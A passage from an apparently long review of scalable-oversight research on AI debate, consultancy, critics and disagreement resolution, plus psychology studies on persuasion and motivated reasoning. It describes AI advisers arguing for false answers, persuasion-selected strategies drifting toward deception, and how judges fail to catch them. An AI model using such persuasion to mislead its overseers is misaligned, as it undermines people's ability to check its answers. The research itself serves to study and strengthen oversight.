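Newer experiments with human judges, in which nobody hid a text, also found that debate helped more than consultancy. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%. Carro and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about unfamiliar technologies. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, and consultancy did not raise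 it.

But all of these consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything such a consultant says will be right 50% of the time, and the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored only 54%. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the right answer. Debate's advantage might therefore come mostly from hearing both sides rather than from the two sides attacking each other.

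In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. They added "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other. On easier QuALITY questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of the gain on easy questions and about three-fifths of it on hard ones, where rebuttal may have added the remaining 3.7 points. Other results suggest that rebuttal did little with these models. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not make AI judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one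 did not make judges less accurate.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) objected to assigning the adviser an answer. He proposed letting the adviser, an AI system, choose its own answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose a judge believes a sound case 55% of the time and an unsound one 45% of the time. A debate before this judge is not much better than a coin toss. But if the adviser can't predict the judge's mistakes and is rewarded whenever the judge believes it, then over many questions it earns the most reward by always defending the correct answer. Its choice of answer is then more accurate than any single verdict by the judge. Roger thought it 70% likely that open consultancy with this training would beat debate on QuALITY.

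The argument assumes that truth has an advantage even when nobody opposes a lie. One commenter on Roger's post replied that someone could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge who heard only one would accept it. A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments defended the even odds, because if an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising at all. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see what supervision adds. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline, but thought the fair comparison was with a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers.

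Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this without any training. On the tasks where the article was hidden from the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the right answer 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate when it advised them alone than when another copy argued against it. When it had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in a debate, but in debates they also rejected more of its right answers.

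This trade can be worthwhile for a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding false answers, even if it lowers overall accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right 88% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95% of the adviser's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. These acceptance rates are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kenton and colleagues found. The judge's accuracy falls from 86% to 82%, but the reliability ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.1, and the chance that an accepted answer is true rises from 90% to 94%.

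A similar pattern appeared when people did the judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them GPT-4 was usually right. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely. This made no overall difference to accuracy, but it helped on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

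### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Accuracy is a poor measure of a method for keeping advisers honest if it partly reflects how often the adviser is honest anyway. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to say. Since the models tested chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, this judge would score highly on accuracy while giving the models no reason to be truthful.

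They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p₀ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. In the version they used for their experiments, the score simplifies to

agent score difference = 2(p₁ − p₀)

A judge who believes everything scores 0, because lying to them works as well as telling the truth. The maximum is 2. The score doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies, so researchers can use it to compare debate with consultancy without deciding what a realistic consultant would do.

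Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters were stronger models, and some had a calculator, which the judge lacked.

| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 |

On these problems, consultancy was much worse than having no adviser. Reading a single argument did little harm, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the conversation, in which the consultant could persuade the judge. Debate did best, but only slightly better than leaving the judge alone, raising the judge's average confidence in the right answer from about 81% to about 85%. The experiment was a small demonstration with one judge model and easy problems. It still supports the complaint that beating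 consultancy is a weak test, and it suggests that debate's large gains on QuALITY depend on how little information an unaided judge has.

### When debaters are selected for persuasiveness

Developers who don't know the right answers can select debaters for winning but not for accuracy. Khan and colleagues therefore asked how accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive, and they needed to measure persuasiveness without using the right answers.

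They had pairs of different debaters argue the same questions twice, swapping sides, and counted how often the judge chose each one's answer. Swapping stops a debater from gaining by drawing the easier side. From these win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. The researchers made some more persuasive by generating more drafts and keeping the best, or by having another model criticise a draft before a rewrite. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time.

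The researchers looked at the right answers only after that. Debaters had higher ratings when defending the truth, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. On a separate set of questions, where each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This held even for judge models other than the one whose preferences had guided the selection. With lone consultants, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness rose, because selection helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer.

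Verified quotations may explain much of this result. Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more of them, and GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than its rivals. Becoming more persuasive here partly meant supplying more genuine evidence, and the story contains more good evidence for the right answer. If nobody could check the evidence, selecting for persuasiveness could just as well favour confident invention. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the result may not show how persuasive a model willing to lie could be.

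Later work found the same trend, though less clearly. Kenton and colleagues tested five debaters on a wider range of tasks and found that more persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. Choosing the best of four drafts made a debater more persuasive but did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used QuALITY again, with smaller models, and improved the debaters' instructions instead of their drafts. They began with 35 sets of instructions, or strategies, in seven styles, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. The strategies competed for 20 generations. After each generation, the researchers usually dropped the losing half and had a model write variations on the winners. In one run, the correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new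 questions was 0.89, but that run used only ten questions, and one of the styles was deliberately inept, which would strengthen the correlation. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations. On new questions, strategies selected for persuasion did at least as well as strategies selected for helping the judge find the right answer.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report that in their benchmark, too, more persuasive debaters had more to gain from telling the truth. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because, when a model debates a copy of itself, they calculate both persuasiveness and the incentive for honesty from the same judge probabilities. The two may therefore rise together partly because of how they are defined. They also found the trend when the judge read a single argument with no opponent, which suggests that opposition is not the only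 possible cause.

The result is also limited because the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' main experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the best debaters. It could follow anything they wrote and lacked only access to the story. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge and debaters the same information, differences in the debaters' persuasiveness hardly affected the judge's accuracy.

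## Does debate help judges who can check the answer themselves?

In the experiments where debate helped most, the judge could not see the evidence, so any genuine quotation was useful. Someone supervising an advanced AI system may instead see the whole question and the proposed answer but lack the ability to tell whether the answer is right. A debater can only point out things this judge could have noticed alone, because there is no missing evidence to supply.

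In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate with judges who can check the answer themselves. They used nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. Three tasks hid an article from the judges. In five other text tasks, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, judges and debaters saw the same material. The ninth task added images.

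Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on the five text tasks, but the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Whether debate was better than answering alone depended on the judge. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. It was also the only judge that could read images, and debate made no significant difference on the image task.

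Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the arguments, and point out that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no more capable than itself. For the other two judges, they find "either small or no benefit". They suggest that training models to judge debates might help, since developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to make them less accurate, possibly because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

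Results with newer models are also mixed. When Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar technologies, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two judges were equally accurate without debate, so something other than unaided accuracy must determine which judges benefit.

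### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested this on tasks that a computer can score exactly, after tracing a misleading result in their earlier experiments to faulty tasks. In those experiments, which used a popular set of programming tasks, debate seemed to make judges accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task said that a date range included both its first and last day, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the official test expected nine.

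The new experiments used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without any mistakes.

A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A critic running on the same model then decided whether to agree with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong.

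Between 60% and 74% of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could look fairly accurate by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a right answer accepted, a false alarm is a wrong answer accepted, and a miss is a right answer rejected. For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a wrong answer rejected, and the false alarms and misses are swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

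Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 74% accurate, but has an F1 of 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who accepts 56 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the 26 wrong ones is also 74% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 0.70.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy for three of the five model pairs and had no measurable effect for the other two. The table also gives error rates, the percentage of answers that the judge or critic misjudged.

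| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge's errors, consultancy | Judge's errors, debate | Critic's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 24% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 37% | 30% | 19% | 22% |
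| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 17% | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 25% | 24% | 22% | 24% |

The experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points in the last two rows. The gain in the first row depends partly on the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With these instructions, the judge sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. For example, it rejected a correct program because it thought the program overwrote the last item of a list, although the preceding line of code prevented that. Simpler instructions raised the judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed it in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the better estimate.

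### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic's error rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower than that judge's. It was slightly higher than the judge's in the gpt-oss pair and about the same in the smaller Qwen pair.

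A debater can be better than its judge at solving problems without meeting this condition. Working alone, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and its judge solved 59%, but gpt-oss-120B was no better than its judge at spotting a wrong program. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. A judge can also benefit from debate even if it can solve few of the problems itself, as Gemini 3 Flash did after solving only 13% of the puzzles alone.

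The other condition is that the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The judges that gained from debate had worked something out in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. But gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of consultancies and only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person confirmed these labels, so the differences between the rates are more reliable than the exact figures.

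One programming task was to build a tree (a branching diagram of linked points) with n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Given only the program, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked that it worked on the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. In the debate, the critic stated the correct minimum. The judge worked out why it was correct, tried a three-point tree that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program failed.

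The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection differently. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge mistakenly gave the program a special rule for 0 when drawing up a table of test cases, then declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence.

These examples make the second condition plausible, but the experiment can't show that it matters by itself, because both conditions failed in the same two pairs. A judge who carefully checked a critic no better than itself might also have gained nothing. In the pairs that succeeded, each judge's macro-F1 with a critic present came within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic's opinion. If judges never do better than their critics, a developer could ask the critic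 directly, unless there was a reason not to trust it.

Elasky and colleagues say their first condition is still a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. They also can't fully separate a critic's advantage from general differences in ability, because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The debater and judge in every pair came from the same developer, so the two models may share blind spots.

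### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In all three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy, a drop equal to 7 to 10 percentage points of all verdicts. The judge rejected right answers about as often in both conditions. For the larger Qwen pair, the published error rates imply that the judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both conditions, but accepted 61% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. Debate therefore raised the reliability ratio from about 1.6 to 2.9, and the chance that an accepted answer was right from 81% to 89%.

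A critic can also help a judge accept a correct answer. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposer's answer, it rejected some correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve, and these mistakes made up 21% of its verdicts. Adding the critic's opinion cut them to under 1%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16% of verdicts to 19%. The proposer's own explanation also prevented most of these mistaken rejections, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers to 28%.

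This may explain why Kenton and colleagues found less benefit when they let the main debater choose its answer. Their second debater had to oppose that answer even if it was right. On the tasks without a hidden article, judges gained some accuracy over consultancy by catching wrong choices, but lost about as much by rejecting right ones. A critic who is allowed to agree doesn't have to argue against a right answer. The two experiments used different models and tasks, though, so this is only a guess.

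Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues reran the debates without rebuttals, the judge in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not change significantly. Leaving out the rebuttals cut the cost of a Claude debate from about $1.55 to about $0.76 per puzzle. Rebuttals might still be useful when developers train models on the verdicts, which this experiment did not involve.

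On the programming problems, the researchers gave the judges more text but no critic by adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and Qwen3-4B got worse by 5.6 points.

### Is a critic who can agree an opponent?

When these results appeared on an online forum, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the procedure sounded more like an elaborate grader than a debate. The critic wins by agreeing with a right answer, so it has no reason to attack one. The researcher argued that oversight methods should be tested in the adversarial case, where each side tries to beat the other. The researcher also worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges with balanced verdicts, and so might overstate debate's benefit. That worry seems minor, because plain error rates fell by 7 to 11 points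 in the same three pairs.

The first objection is harder to answer. Elasky and colleagues had the critic say what it thinks so that they could compare it fairly with a consultant that does the same. Their experiment therefore tests whether a judge can use a sincere second opinion from a more capable model. It provides little evidence about a critic that would mislead the judge to win.

Even sincere critics sometimes rejected correct answers. They did so in 3% to 11% of their verdicts on the programming problems and under 2% on the puzzles. Critics who rejected correct programs had usually traced through the code incorrectly. One forgot that a counter went down at the end of each step, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because a false account of what a program does is easy to believe if nobody runs the program, while a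 false rule for a puzzle can be checked against several examples. For the same reason, a deceptive critic would presumably do better on code than on puzzles.

### Letting the advisers settle it

If weak judges struggle to referee an argument, the advisers could resolve it themselves instead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. They compared three ways of advising a weak judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B. In a debate, each adviser defended its original answer for five turns. Independent advisers each argued their case without seeing the other's. In disagreement resolution, the advisers looked for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer after each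 exchange.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's first answer, no judge | 64.6% |

Much of debate's apparently large improvement over a judge answering alone comes from narrowing the choice to two answers, because guessing at random between them would score 50%. These judges did no better than that with debate, and they did better when the advisers never replied to each other.

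The judge contributed little to the success of disagreement resolution. The advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Always believing the better adviser in each pair would have worked slightly better, but that adviser was right nearly twice as often as its partner. When Jiang and colleagues picked questions so that each adviser started out right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%. Following either adviser's initial answer would have scored about 50% on these questions, so disagreement resolution must have moved the advisers towards the truth more often than away from it.

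Disagreement resolution depends on honest advisers, which Jiang and colleagues assume. If both advisers agree on the same wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it because no opponent objects. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can assume the advisers are honest, and it needs less help from them when the judge is stronger. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

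### How wide a gap can criticism bridge?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model being overseen grows. They had 13 models debate and judge one another, and measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge could withstand very persuasive debaters. But more capable judges know more of the answers to begin with, so the trend doesn't show that the debates helped them.

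They then projected these trends to larger gaps and found that success fell as the gap grew. At 400 rating points, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one. The estimates for the other three oversight methods they tested were lower, at 9% to 14%. But a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate at that gap would be barely better than guessing. The estimate is also rough, because the models they tested spanned only about 270 points and each set had 20 questions.

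Criticism helps much less when the judge can check answers as well as the critic can. Elasky and colleagues gave the programming debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Its macro-F1 was 0.81 after a consultancy and 0.84 after a debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The gap shrank because the stronger judge did better than the weaker one after consultancies, but no better after debates.

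So criticism helps most when the judge can understand and test an objection but probably wouldn't have thought of it. Gemma 7B seems to have been too weak a judge for this, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was too strong when it judged copies of itself. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were apparently in between, since debates between much stronger AI systems made them more accurate. Whether a judge benefits also depends on the question, because the same judge may be able to test a claim about a coloured grid but not one about a long program. Elasky and colleagues therefore advise developers to try a sample of questions with known answers first, and to use debate only if the critic outperforms the judge on them. A developer who wants help judging research proposals would have trouble finding such a sample.

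## Does knowing the subject protect an audience from false arguments?

The judges compared so far differed in what they could see and how well they could reason, but audiences also differ in how much they already know. Gorgias agreed that an orator would be no more convincing than a doctor to people who know medicine. Psychologists have found some evidence that knowledgeable listeners catch false arguments that fool novices, but also evidence that knowledge helps people defend whatever they already believe.

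Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told university students about a proposal to require a comprehensive examination for graduation. Half the students heard that the rule might start the next year, and so apply to them, while the other half heard that it might start in ten years. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics, and others heard weak ones based on opinions and anecdotes. The researchers attributed the arguments either to a local high-school class or to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments mattered most to students whom the rule might affect, and the prestige of the source mattered most to the others.

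To judge an argument well, a listener who cares about the question must also be able to think about it. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a message while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, apparently because it interrupted the thoughts each kind would have prompted.

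Petty and Cacioppo built these results into the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking through the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this respond mainly to the arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's reputation.

People who know a subject should be better able to think through arguments about it. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) tested this in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They asked students who favoured environmental preservation to list what they knew and had done about it, and later gave them a message arguing against it. The messages varied in the strength of their arguments, and some made the same points at greater length. Students who had listed little found the longer messages more convincing, while those who had listed a lot responded to the strength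 of the arguments instead.

But none of these experiments tested whether people can recognise the truth. Petty and Cacioppo classed an argument as strong if people in a pilot test had mostly favourable thoughts about it. By that standard, a false argument with plausible invented statistics can count as strong. Thoughtful listeners give true claims an advantage only if the arguments for those claims usually seem stronger. Wood and colleagues measured how much students could recall about the environment, whether or not it was correct.

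### Knowledge as a way to defend existing views

Someone who knows a lot about a subject can also think of more objections to an unwelcome argument. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked students to read arguments about gun control and affirmative action and to be even-handed. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and they spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections. When they could choose their sources from a list, they tended to choose ones from their own side. These tendencies were strongest among the students who knew most about politics, whose views became more extreme after reading arguments from both sides.

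Neither topic has a single correct answer, so the students who rejected opposing arguments may have been right. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) avoided this difficulty in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by giving about 1,100 American adults an arithmetic problem. One version described a trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
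| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. A quick reader may conclude that the cream works because a larger number of people improved with it than without it. Most participants got this wrong, though those with better numerical skills were more likely to get it right.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone down or up in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings to make the correct answer favour one side of the political argument or the other. Partisans with weak numerical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. For those with strong skills, the difference was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their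 ability selectively, accepting the quick reading when it suited them and doing the division when it didn't.

Later studies have not supported the claim that numeracy makes this bias worse. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the larger gap among the most numerate. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used questions about immigration and found the basic bias but no greater polarisation among numerate people, though it recruited far fewer participants than planned. *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) also found no link between numeracy and the bias.

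The basic pattern also may not be a bias. Members of opposing parties differ in their factual beliefs as well as their loyalties, and even someone with no loyalties would judge new evidence partly by what they already believed. Suppose a study of handgun bans is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study always gets the right result, while a worthless one reports each result half the time. The study reports that bans increase crime.

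A reader who was 90% sure that bans reduce crime should now put the chance that the study is sound at 17%, while a reader who was 90% sure of the opposite should put it at 64%. They disagree about the quality of the same study, though neither wants a particular answer. Both also move in the direction of the evidence. The first reader's confidence that bans reduce crime, for example, should fall from 90% to 75%. This simple model can't explain why Taber and Lodge's students moved further apart, because one such study on each side would leave both readers where they started.

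In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the effects of political loyalties from those of factual beliefs. Across three studies, they measured what people believed about an issue before showing them evidence. Political identity affected people's judgments even after the researchers accounted for those beliefs, but its effect was no larger among better reasoners. Existing factual beliefs, however, fairly consistently had a stronger effect on better reasoners. Reasoning ability may therefore not make people more partisan, but it doesn't stop their mistaken beliefs from affecting how they judge new evidence.

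### Confidence protects some people, but expertise may not

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured confidence, self-rated expertise and resistance to false arguments in the same people. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI system instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. This was a form of consultancy, because nobody argued the other side.

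In the first experiment, 123 students ended by talking with GPT-4.5 about a question they had been unsure about. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them, it persuaded them 76% of the time if it was right and 82% of the time if it was wrong. The difference was not significant, and the students' accuracy on that question went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after.

The fourth experiment used questions on which people were about 90% confident, and some participants had a human adviser. Human advisers were persuasive 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The advantage of arguing for the truth looks larger for human advisers than for GPT-5, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.271).

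Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant, and found that the truth advantage depended on how confident the participant had been. The table shows their model's predicted persuasion rates. The last two columns assume that the adviser is equally likely to argue for the truth or a falsehood.

| Listener's initial confidence | Persuaded of the truth | Persuaded of a falsehood | Reliability ratio | Chance an adopted answer is true |
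|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.3 | 56% |

People who were confident and right were much harder to persuade, while people who were confident and wrong gave way almost as easily as people who were unsure. If confidence only made people stubborn, it would have protected both groups. True answers also lost their advantage over false ones when the adviser just stated an answer without arguing for it. So the people who were confidently right probably knew something that helped them find fault with a false argument once they heard it.

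Part of this may be due to the adviser's own difficulty in arguing for falsehoods. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it was supposed to defend day 5. Across all questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a falsehood, but only once in 1,467 conversations when arguing for the truth. When conversations that ended in a concession were excluded, the overall truth advantage was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), although its link with confidence remained. AI advisers might also be more persuasive when defending the answer they would have given anyway. On these questions that was usually the truth, so the experiments can't separate this effect from an advantage of truth itself.

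Confidence therefore helps an audience that is already right, but it is a poor sign that the audience is right. When participants said they were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. The researchers deliberately chose questions that people find difficult, so people are probably better calibrated on everyday matters. But a developer who picked the most confident judges for similarly difficult questions would pick almost as many who were wrong as who were right.

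Participants in the first three experiments also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise were more accurate before the conversations and slightly more confident, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were if anything easier. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted a little better. The adviser's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard-deviation increase in this trait. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which the ability to evaluate an argument helps little without the motivation to do so.

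These self-ratings are weak evidence about expertise, since only 3% were "advanced". A student who has taken one physics course may know enough to get more answers right, but not enough to find the error in a fluent argument for the wrong answer about which way a balloon moves.

### Noticing falsehoods without distrusting the source

People who can't evaluate an argument might at least learn which advisers to trust. In the third experiment, 420 students either discussed four questions with an adviser or read only its answers. The adviser was either right on all four or wrong on all four. On the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the adviser always argued for a false answer.

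When students learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of them on the last question, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.351). Every claim on the last question was false, so these figures compare advisers' records rather than true and false claims. An adviser could talk many students out of a correct and confident belief, and its earlier errors did nothing to prevent this unless someone pointed them out.

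The students had noticed some of those errors. During the first four conversations, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers an adviser urged on them but only 48% of the false ones. They apparently rejected false claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not sure enough to trust the adviser less for disagreeing.

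Feedback did not always make people think harder about the arguments, either. In the first experiment, the truth advantage, measured by changes in confidence, was smaller when the adviser had always been wrong than when it had always been right. The elaboration likelihood model suggests the opposite, because people who distrust an adviser should examine its claims more carefully. Students may instead have chosen the opposite of whatever an adviser with a bad record recommended, which requires no thought about the argument.

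Goldman's novice could use track records to choose between experts, but these students could do so only when someone else supplied the correct answers. People who ask an AI system about their diet, career or history homework will often have no such record, or will get it too late.

### Judges who begin on opposite sides

A debate supplies an opponent who can point out errors as they happen, which might protect uncertain listeners in the way that knowledge protects confident ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested this by asking Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Across the two subjects, people were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

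On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13), so it doesn't establish that debate mostly helps people who are already close to the truth. The difference arose mainly because the mainstream group did worse than the sceptics after consultancy, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.11). After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate. Mainstream views therefore gave people no clear protection against a single misleading adviser, even on a subject they had lived through.

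Carro and colleagues chose subjects that people know less about, such as mirror life, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They first asked participants about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed. Participants then judged a related specific claim before and after a debate. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main comparison between debate and consultancy involved 172 of them.

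| Procedure | Initial general belief | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
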